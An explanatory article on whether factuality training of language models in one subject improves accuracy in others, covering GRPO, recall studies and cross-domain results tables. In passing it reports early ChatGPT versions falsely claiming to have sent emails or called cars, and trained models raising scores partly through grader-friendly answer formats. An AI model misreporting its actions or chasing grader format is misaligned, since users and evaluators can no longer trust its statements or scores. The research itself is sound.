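# Does training a language model to be factually accurate in one subject make it accurate in others?

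## What is factuality training, and what could carry over from one subject to another?

Factuality training is further training that rewards a language model for true statements or penalizes it for false ones. It aims to reduce hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported statements as true. Developers have such rewards mainly for subjects where a computer can easily check answers, such as mathematics, code and trivia, but people ask the same models about nearly everything. Whether accuracy spreads from the checkable subjects to the rest is a question of cross-domain transfer, which is the effect of training in one domain (a subject area, such as medicine or regional history) on accuracy in another.

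Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding correct answers to many thousands of mathematics problems. A user then asks it who commanded the losing side in a minor seventeenth-century battle, and how critics received a now-forgotten novel. The first question has one right answer, but perhaps only two or three documents on the web contain it. The second mixes checkable facts, such as which newspapers reviewed the novel and when, with a judgement about how warm the reviews were, and nobody has written an answer key for it. The mathematics training might improve both answers, leave them unchanged, or make their tone more careful without correcting the mistakes.

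### The training methods

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described this stage as imitating all the content on the web. Most of a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights without looking anything up, comes from pretraining. A pretrained model is not yet much use as an assistant. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in real text.

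Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by demonstration. People write questions with good answers, and the model continues training to predict the next token, now on these examples. McGill University's *More on Large Language Models and RLHF*, a set of lecture slides, equates the method with imitation learning.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, and people say which of two they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Preference optimisation, best known in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The pairs need not reflect human preferences. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), for example,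 built them from factuality scores for biographies and medical answers.

A verifiable reward is a score based on a check rather than an opinion. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a test, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists training on such rewards, along with instruction tuning and preference tuning, as one of the main methods developers use after pretraining.

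### One update, worked by hand

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of training on verifiable rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers.

Say the question is how many divisors 360 has. The model samples five answers: 24, 18, 20, 12 and 36. Only 24 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. GRPO turns each reward r into an "advantage":

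advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The mean is 0.2. The squared deviations are 0.64 for the right answer and 0.04 for each of the four wrong ones, 0.80 in total. Dividing by five gives 0.16, whose square root is 0.4. The right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. (This uses the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by four instead of five would give about +1.79 and −0.45, with no change to the logic.)

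The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the answer "24", including any working before it, more probable, with a weight of 2, and every token of the wrong answers less probable, with a weight of 0.5. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The process repeats for each question. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers per question.

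That update used only the model's own samples. If all five answers had been wrong, every reward would have been 0, no answer would have differed from the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on questions that are much too hard or much too easy. Because it relies on the model's own samples, the method mostly shifts probability among answers that the model can already produce. *DeepSeekMath* found a sign of this. After reinforcement learning, a majority vote over several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the samples was right did not rise. That is one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, and researchers still argue about how far the pattern holds for reasoning, where a model can combine familiar steps into a new solution. A model has less scope to do this when it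 has to recall a fact such as a commander's name.

### Why mathematics rewards cannot supply a missing name

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how little information a right-or-wrong reward contains. A demonstration of a thousand tokens gives the model something to learn at every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives about one bit for the whole answer. One of the company's mathematics runs used roughly 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Those bits concern only whether answers to mathematics problems were correct.

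Rewards for answering history questions could, in principle, teach the model a new fact. If the developer asked about this battle and the model happened to guess the commander's name, GRPO would reinforce that answer. Rewards for mathematics can't teach the name this way, because they would be the same if someone else had commanded the army. Training on mathematics does change weights that the model also uses for history, so it can change the model's answer about the battle, but it can't steer that answer towards the correct name unless the model already has some trace of it.

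This limit doesn't apply to some facts, because a model can work them out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) separates arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, from facts that follow systematically from others. The number of divisors of 360 is systematic, so a model can find it by reasoning better, whereas a person's birthday is arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Their journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough lower bound on errors in a simplified setting. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20%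 of birthdays wrong. The bound applies before any later training, which can teach the model to decline to answer but doesn't make the birthdays learnable. The losing commander's name is also close to arbitrary, though a model that had learned the regiment's history might infer it from who led the regiment that year.

### Three things that could carry over

The first candidate is recall. A model's weights often hold facts that its answers don't show. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and having it continue the text or answer a question at that point. They tested recall with four ordinary questions, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this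 band first play), and counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered all four correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when the models didn't reason in writing first. Models did worse on obscure facts mostly because of recall. The share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare subjects, while the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points.

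Four out of four is a strict standard. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so a model may well have stored nothing about a battle that appears only in a county history. Still, the gap is large, and studies using other methods have found it too. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several more studies with the same finding. Training in one subject might improve retrieval in general, and in *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that rewarding a model for correct answers helps it recall facts it has already stored.

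Recognizing ignorance is a different skill from recall. The model has to detect that it has no reliable basis for the commander's name it is about to give, and then abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Improving this skill reduces false answers without adding true ones. It could help even with facts that aren't stored in the model's weights, which better recall can't do.

A general disposition to honesty would be broader still. A model may have a good internal signal that it is guessing and still state the guess as fact, because past rewards favoured confident answers. An honest disposition would govern how the model uses that signal, including whether it marks a guess as a guess and whether it makes up a newspaper review to support a claim about the novel. Of the candidates, this one would apply most widely in subjects without answer keys, because a critic can present a disputable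 judgement honestly or dishonestly even where no one can mark it right or wrong. It is also the hardest to measure, since an experiment that counts correct answers will mostly miss it.

### Schulman's account of guessing

In a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman offered an explanation of where the guessing comes from and how to train it away. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* dates the lecture to 19 April, and the news site The Decoder summarised the argument. Schulman pictured a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as a small function that reads from the graph and writes answers. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to report what it has stored. If a demonstration gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that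 fact is not in the graph, the model learns to produce a plausible title without having stored the answer, even though the demonstration is true. Demonstrations that are wrong, or that decline too readily, can instead teach a model to withhold facts it has.

The people who write demonstrations can't avoid the problem by taking more care, because they don't know what a given model has stored. Reinforcement learning doesn't require that knowledge, because it scores answers the model produces itself. If the model habitually makes up names, most of them will be wrong and score badly. In Schulman's account, the model learns how to phrase doubt from demonstrations and when to express it from reinforcement learning.

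This depends on the reward. In the example of the 360 divisors, if one of the wrong answers were "I don't know" instead, it would score 0 under a plain 1-or-0 reward and get the same −0.5 advantage as a wrong number, so the update would discourage both equally. If wrong answers score −1, the rewards become 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, and the advantages are +1.75 for the right answer, +0.5 for "I don't know" and −0.75 for each wrong answer. Goldberg proposed graded scores of this sort but warned that they are hard to set, since a model may learn to decline far too often. Schulman also pointed out that the reward model OpenAI then used could rank two answers but not measure how much more correct one was, and that the people supplying the rankings sometimes lacked the information to check a claim.

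Some readers of Goldberg's essay were not persuaded. One pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, had reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF; another replied that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. A third doubted that the argument holds when fine-tuning changes all the weights, since training may then add the missing fact to the graph. Later experiments give more support to the half of the account that concerns imitation. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) cites studies of short answers in which fine-tuning on correct but unfamiliar facts made models less accurate. Separate evidence is needed to show that reinforcement learning corrects this problem, and that it does so outside the rewarded subjects.

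### Two hypotheses and a way to compare them

Schulman hoped reinforcement learning would teach a model to answer when it knows the fact and express doubt when it doesn't, a rule that isn't tied to any subject. But a model could earn similar rewards with a cruder rule. Goldberg's example is "never answer questions about people", which prevents many errors in a trivia set but doesn't help with questions about battles or novels. Both rules earn the same reward as long as they give the same answers on the training questions.

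On the general-skill hypothesis, training instils something like Schulman's rule, or a better way of searching memory, and the model applies it everywhere. On the subject-by-subject hypothesis, training strengthens access to particular kinds of fact and teaches local rules about when to decline. The transfer ratio puts a number on the difference:

transfer ratio = (gain in the target domain from training elsewhere) / (gain in the target domain from training in that domain itself)

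If a model answers 40% of regional history questions correctly, training it with rewards for history might raise that to 60%, while training it with rewards for mathematics instead might raise it to 45%. The gain from mathematics divided by the gain from history is 5/20, or 0.25. A ratio of zero means the outside training did nothing, one means it worked as well as training on the subject itself, and a negative ratio means it did harm. Yang and colleagues use a fraction of the same form to measure how much of the gain from a full training run a model can get from only part of the data.

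If the general-skill hypothesis is right, the ratio should stay near one even for distant subjects, and training on a few well-checked subjects should be enough for all the others. If models instead learn accuracy separately in each subject, the ratio should be moderate between similar subjects, such as two sets of trivia questions, and close to zero between mathematics and regional history. Developers would then have to widen reward coverage (the range of subjects and question types for which a reward exists) one subject at a time. The amount of transfer may also differ among the candidates. For example, recognition of ignorance might transfer well and recall hardly at all, and a single ratio for "accuracy" can hide such differences.

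How much carries over may also depend on the model. Schulman told Patel that a weaker model might need a lot of effort in each domain, while a stronger one might do the right thing in a domain without any training there. He also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, and that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked an ability generalised to all sorts of abilities outside the examples. This gives some support to the idea that a general skill carries over, but it is an anecdote told from memory, without a published measurement. It also concerns only what the model can do, which is a much smaller body of fact than history.

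When training in the target domain itself gains only a point or two, the ratio is unreliable because a small change in the denominator changes the result greatly. Some apparent transfer may also be only practice at giving short answers in the form that the grader accepts. For the reception of the novel, the ratio cannot be calculated until someone builds a reward for literary criticism, since the denominator depends on training with one.

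## Does rewarding correct answers to factual questions improve recall of other facts?

Trivia questions come with answer keys, so researchers can reward a model for answering some of them correctly and then test it on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this in May 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They told each model to answer with a single short phrase and no reasoning, so that any improvement would have to come from recall. They trained the models with GRPO, sampling five answers per question. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer 1 if it meant the same as the key and 0 if it didn't.

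The questions came from four public collections. TriviaQA contains quiz questions on history, science, entertainment and more. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. PopQA has many questions about obscure people, places and works. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and small models nearly always fail on them.

A model could do well on the test by memorizing facts from the training questions. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues found the most similar training questions for each test question and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. If one did, they dropped the test question. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of the remaining questions that each model answered correctly, before and after four kinds of training.

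| Model | Question set | Before | Supervised | Rejection | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| | Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| | PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| | SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
| | Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
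| | PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| | SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| | Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| | PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
| | SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

On benchmarks other than SimpleQA, reinforcement learning (RL) raised scores by about 10 percentage points on average. On Natural Questions, it brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost level with the 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 34.64% without RL. The same training raised the larger model's score to 49.61%. PPO, a different RL algorithm, gave nearly the same results as GRPO.

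The other methods used the same training questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the answers in the key. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose quickly on the training questions but hardly changed on the test questions, roughly as Schulman's account of imitation predicts. For DPO, Yang and colleagues paired the right answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. For rejection fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question five times and trained it on one of its correct answers, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. Rejection fine-tuning helped more, but on Natural Questions Llama's accuracy peaked early and then collapsed.

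This ranking is less clear on PopQA, where supervised fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of the reinforcement learning gain for Llama and OLMo, and nearly all of it for Qwen. PopQA's questions are built from a small set of templates, so practice with the templates may help a model regardless of the training method.

Yang and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement without training. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers barely helped. Asking the model to reason before answering helped more, but inconsistently and never as much as reinforcement learning.

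### How training moves a buried answer to the top

Yang and colleagues explain the gain as better access to facts the model had already stored. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question and counted the correct ones. They then took the questions for which the model's single preferred answer had been wrong and checked how many it got right after training. On Natural Questions, the trained model got about 52% right where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and about 84% where at least 65 had been. Even where no sample had been correct, it got 6–13% right.

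They also varied how many attempts the models got at each question, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With one or two attempts, a trained model often did as well as the original model did with 16 or 32. At 256 attempts the gap had narrowed substantially, so the original model could usually reach the same answers if it tried often enough. Training had turned them from unlikely answers into the most likely ones. This is good evidence that training mostly reorders the answers a model can already give, but weaker evidence that the original model had stored them all as facts, because with 256 attempts a model can also guess some years and countries by luck.

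The hardest questions were the most useful for training. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Yang and colleagues sorted the training questions by how often the original model had answered them correctly in 128 samples, and trained separate models on equal-sized subsets. The questions it had never answered correctly made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70% of the gain, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages come from separate training runs, so they don't sum to 100. A mixture of the first two groups matched the full gain.

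A model can learn from questions it seems never to answer correctly, because training occasionally samples a correct answer. Suppose it names the right commander once in every 500 attempts. A batch of 128 samples would miss the name 77% of the time, so the model would usually appear not to know it. The training run goes through the questions eight times and samples five answers each time, and those 40 attempts have about an 8% chance of including the name at least once. If the name appears, GRPO reinforces it, making it more likely on the next pass. With 1,800 questions like this one, the model would answer about 140 correctly at least once, even if it didn't improve during training. Yang and colleagues found that the average reward on such questions started near zero and climbed steadily.

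Easy questions teach less, because five right answers give GRPO no more to learn from than five wrong ones.

This explains how the model learns the facts it trains on. But the model was never rewarded for recalling the test facts, so something more general must have carried over. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) offer one possible explanation in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained small models on made-up countries and capitals. One model saw each fact in five forms, such as a statement, a question and a label followed by a colon, while another saw only statements. Both then learned a new set of capitals from statements alone. When tested on the new capitals in two forms that neither model had practised, the statement-only model recalled 1.2% on average and the five-form model recalled 98.5%.

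Practice helped even when the facts weren't about capitals or weren't true. Earlier practice with currencies brought recall of the new capitals to 94.4%, and practice with capitals matched to the wrong countries brought it to 68.1%. But practice hardly helped with some requests that were worded quite differently. Asked to complete a phrase such as "France's capital is", the five-form model was right only 16.5% of the time. Jang and colleagues used supervised training, so their experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. If reinforcement learning works similarly, some of what carries over is skill at answering a certain form of question, which could help in any subject but might not help when the wording changes.

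### Recall in a model that reasons first

Yang and colleagues had not allowed reasoning, but Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first found that adding "think step-by-step" to the instructions raised the model's recall by about one point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but didn't help on mathematics. They concluded that the model wasn't reasoning as well as it could when recalling facts.

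They then trained it on TriviaQA. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the key exactly and half a point if it only contained the right answer. The model lost 0.1 points if it failed to mark its answer with the required tags. Ma and Hewitt scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the same string as the key, apart from minor normalization. For the looser score, another model extracts the response's single final answer, which counts as right if it contains a correct answer.

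| Question set | Exact match, before and after | Gain | Extracted answer, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 27.1 | 60.1 → 70.0 | 9.9 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 12.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 9.5 | 25.5 → 27.6 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 → 4.1 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 → 74.5 | 3.0 | – | – |

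HotpotQA questions require combining two or more facts, and StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no questions that need some inference. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning gave smaller gains of 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions by the looser score. Training it to give the answer key's answers without any reasoning made it much less accurate than before, and it got about 26% of TriviaQA questions right on a similar measure.

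Reasoning can help a model recall a single fact in at least two ways. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, apparently because the model had more computation before it answered. Related facts also helped. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when it answered directly, but right after it listed the kings. It also got him right when Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and supplied the list with the answer removed.

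This kind of self-prompting can lead to wrong answers when the model generates false facts. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

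Neither mechanism clearly explains what GPT-OSS-20B learned. Training lengthened its reasoning on TriviaQA only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a consistent improvement in the reasoning's quality. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore in its reasoning and then answered with an invented "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. This looks more like the change Yang and colleagues found in models that didn't reason at all, where training just made the right answer more likely.

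### How much of the gain is answer format?

In Ma and Hewitt's results, the exact-match gain is about three times the gain by the looser score on Natural Questions, and more than four times on HotpotQA. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B answered 30.7% of Natural Questions correctly but matched the exact wording of the key on only 6.0%. The reward for an exact match was twice the reward for a longer answer containing it, so the model learned to be brief. Brevity is useful but isn't recall, so the looser score better indicates how many more facts the model could produce. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found a similar effect in models trained on mathematics, where changes in answer format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice questions in other subjects.

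A judge model should be less sensitive to wording, but wording can still affect its grades. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and 5 from after. Correct answers rose from 56 to 64 by the human count and from 45 to 59 by the judge's. If the judge missed correct answers at those rates throughout, Llama's 16-point gain on Natural Questions would shrink to about 13. The samples are too small to correct the figures precisely, but some of the reported gain probably comes from answers that are easier to grade.

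Format can't explain most of the gain, though. When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with an exact-match reward, Llama scored only 32.12% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.39% with the judge. An exact-match reward is the strictest way to train a model to match the answer key's format, so this run should have done well if format were the main cause. Yang and colleagues blame the poor result on sparse rewards, since the model often got nothing for a correct answer in different words. Ma and Hewitt may have avoided this problem by giving half a point to answers that contained the right one.

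### Why SimpleQA hardly moves

None of the methods Yang and colleagues tried changed accuracy on SimpleQA much. After reinforcement learning on its questions, OLMo gained less than a point, and Llama and Qwen got slightly worse. The models started at about 4%. If every question had a 4% chance of a correct answer, all five samples would be wrong 82% of the time, leaving GRPO no correct answer to compare with the wrong ones. The true share of all-wrong groups is probably higher, because correct answers tend to cluster on a few easier questions. The result fits *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which found that the number of successful groups of samples, rather than the number of attempts or problems, predicts when reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing tendencies.

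Sparse rewards don't fully explain the weak results on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues also trained models on the other question sets, where correct answers were common enough to learn from, and saw little improvement on SimpleQA. They suggest that most SimpleQA questions require facts that models of this size haven't stored. If so, improving how the models search their memory would help little.

Larger models may behave differently. According to Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but can't state directly, and it helps most with obscure facts and with questions asked in the reverse direction. The strongest models store nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test, so they have many rare facts that training might help them recall. Yang and colleagues tested their larger models only on Natural Questions, so it is unclear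 whether their method fails on SimpleQA in general or only with small models.

### How distant are these transfers?

Yang and colleagues trained models on one question set and tested them on another, again removing test questions that repeated a training fact. Accuracy rose for almost every pairing that didn't involve SimpleQA. This is transfer between datasets whose subjects overlap heavily, although Yang and colleagues describe the target questions as out-of-distribution and the sets do differ in phrasing and difficulty. All the sets ask short questions with short answers, mostly about people, places, events and works. A model trained on TriviaQA, for example, has already practised on history, science and entertainment before it is tested on Natural Questions.

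The filter also lets closely related facts through. A test question may ask who wrote the Harry Potter books even if a training question asked who created Hermione Granger, since Yang and colleagues count these as different facts. Training on one could make the model more likely to answer "J.K. Rowling" to the other. Ma and Hewitt describe no filter between TriviaQA and their other question sets. They also trained only on TriviaQA, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio by comparing their 4.2-point gain with the gain from training on Natural Questions.

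Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested transfer between more distantly related facts in PopQA. They trained models on facts that seemed to be absent from pretraining text and tested them on facts that appeared there often, using only questions that the model had failed in three separate runs for both sets. The training and test questions also asked about different relations, so a model might train on people's occupations and be tested on who wrote particular books. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0 to 10.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 0 to 7.05% for a 30-billion-parameter model, while accuracy after supervised fine-tuning stayed below 1%. The models would probably have answered a few of the test questions correctly on another try without any training, but the low scores after supervised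 fine-tuning suggest that this effect is small.

Yang and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's success to the combination of fresh samples and a penalty for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that fresh samples matter more than the penalty, at least for the questions they tested. Qwen3-8B reached 9.62% when repeatedly fine-tuned on its own latest correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 10.1% it reached under GRPO. It reached 2.40% when trained on correct answers sampled only once, at the start.

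*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for Yang and colleagues' method, which it used as a baseline. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions and from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA, and Qwen3-8B gained about one point on each. However, Ying and colleagues gave the model a few retrieved facts with every question, which may have taught it to use those instead of its memory, and they trained for one pass instead of eight. Qwen2.5-7B also gained only 2.6 points on HotpotQA, so there was little improvement to transfer. The gains from another baseline, a standard GRPO run, carried over for Qwen3-8B, which improved by 10.5 points on TriviaQA, but not for Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer between question sets evidently depends on the model and the training set-up.

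The most distant transfer in these experiments was from trivia to mathematics. After training on TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 80.9% to 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was a statistically significant gain. With "think step-by-step" in the instructions, it scored 80.4% both before and after training. A real gain in mathematical ability should have appeared under both sets of instructions, so the training may only have changed how the model reasons by default.

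## Does training on one kind of factual writing make other kinds more accurate?

A trivia answer is usually a name or a date, so a judge model can mark it right or wrong as a whole. A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so researchers split it into atomic claims (short statements that each make a single checkable point), compare each claim with a source, and report the share the source supports.

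In FActScore, a common version of this procedure, GPT-3.5 lists the claims and a smaller model checks them against a Wikipedia article. Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, was born in Paris and plays the flute. Ma was born in Paris in 1955 and plays the cello, so the article supports one claim in three and the score is 33%. Because the score is the share of claims that the article supports, a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims as well as by correcting them.

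Human fact-checking is too slow to use for training. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* notes that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. In that 2023 paper, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced preference training based on automatic scoring of individual claims. They had a language model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, then scored them. Each person's ten biographies made 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair became the preferred answer for DPO. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

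They then tested the models on new people and new medical conditions. In Llama-2-7B's biographies, the average number of correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and the number of incorrect claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0. In its medical answers, incorrect claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5, while correct claims rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5. When people checked biographies written by an older Llama model, they found that the share of correct claims had risen from 58% to 85%.

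Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no Wikipedia article. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed. Training with this score raised Llama-2's accuracy on biographies from 70% to 85%, while training with the Wikipedia score raised it to 90%. They tested biographies after training on biographies and medical answers after training on medical answers, so they didn't measure transfer, although they describe their results as covering several domains.

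### Biographies, plots and medical terms

Newman and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of factual writing makes other kinds more accurate in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (July 2025). They used biographies (7,207 training topics), plots of books and films (2,257), and explanations of medical terms (500). The model being trained first wrote ten texts on each topic. The researchers split these texts into claims, removed those that seemed false, and had another model join the rest into a paragraph. If no claims remained, they used an apology for not knowing the subject instead. They then fine-tuned the original model to imitate the results. This is supervised training, so it doesn't reward individual answers.

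Newman and colleagues filtered the claims in two ways. The document filter used MiniCheck, a small checking model, to compare each claim with a Wikipedia text. The other filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They thought accuracy might transfer if probes detect a general signal of the model's knowledge, though they trained a separate probe for each domain.

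As a control, they also kept a random selection of claims, as many as the other filters kept. The table gives the percentage of claims that the reference text supported, for models trained and tested in the same domain.

| Model | Domain | Before | Random filter | Document filter | Probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 29.6 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| | Plots | 13.6 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
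| | Medical terms | 34.6 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 31.6 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| | Plots | 47.4 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| | Medical terms | 33.2 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The probe kept more false claims than the document filter did. The documents did not support about 14% of the claims it kept in Mistral's biographies, yet training on the claims the probe kept gave the better result. Training on text from Wikipedia itself brought Mistral only to 54.9%. This agrees with Schulman's warning that true but unfamiliar demonstrations teach a model to guess.

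In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found the same thing in a small study of biographies. A Llama-2 model that could look facts up wrote biographies with 55% of claims correct. When they fine-tuned the model without lookup on those biographies, 35.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9% after training on its own writing. When they used DPO to make it prefer the looked-up biographies to its own, its accuracy fell to 23.5%.

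To test transfer, Newman and colleagues ran the models trained in one domain on the other two. The next table gives all their cross-domain results. "Claims" is the average number of claims per answer, excluding abstentions.

| Tested on | Trained on | Filter | Mistral: % supported | Claims | % abstaining | Llama-2: % supported | Claims | % abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | – | – | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 | 31.6 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
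| | Plots | Document | 67.9 | 13.4 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 34.3 |
| | Plots | Probe | 68.6 | 13.7 | 44.5 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 44.6 |
| | Medical | Document | 50.5 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 46.6 | 8.9 | 35.9 |
| | Medical | Probe | 56.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 49.2 | 9.5 | 32.4 |
| Plots | – | – | 13.6 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| | Biographies | Document | 58.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 51.9 | 14.4 | 0.4 |
| | Biographies | Probe | 59.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 53.2 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
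| | Medical | Document | 47.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 38.2 | 7.7 | 36.2 |
| | Medical | Probe | 54.1 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| Medical | – | – | 34.6 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| | Biographies | Document | 52.9 | 21.0 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| | Biographies | Probe | 53.6 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| | Plots | Document | 50.6 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 0.5 |
| | Plots | Probe | 52.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 45.2 | 22.9 | 0.4 |

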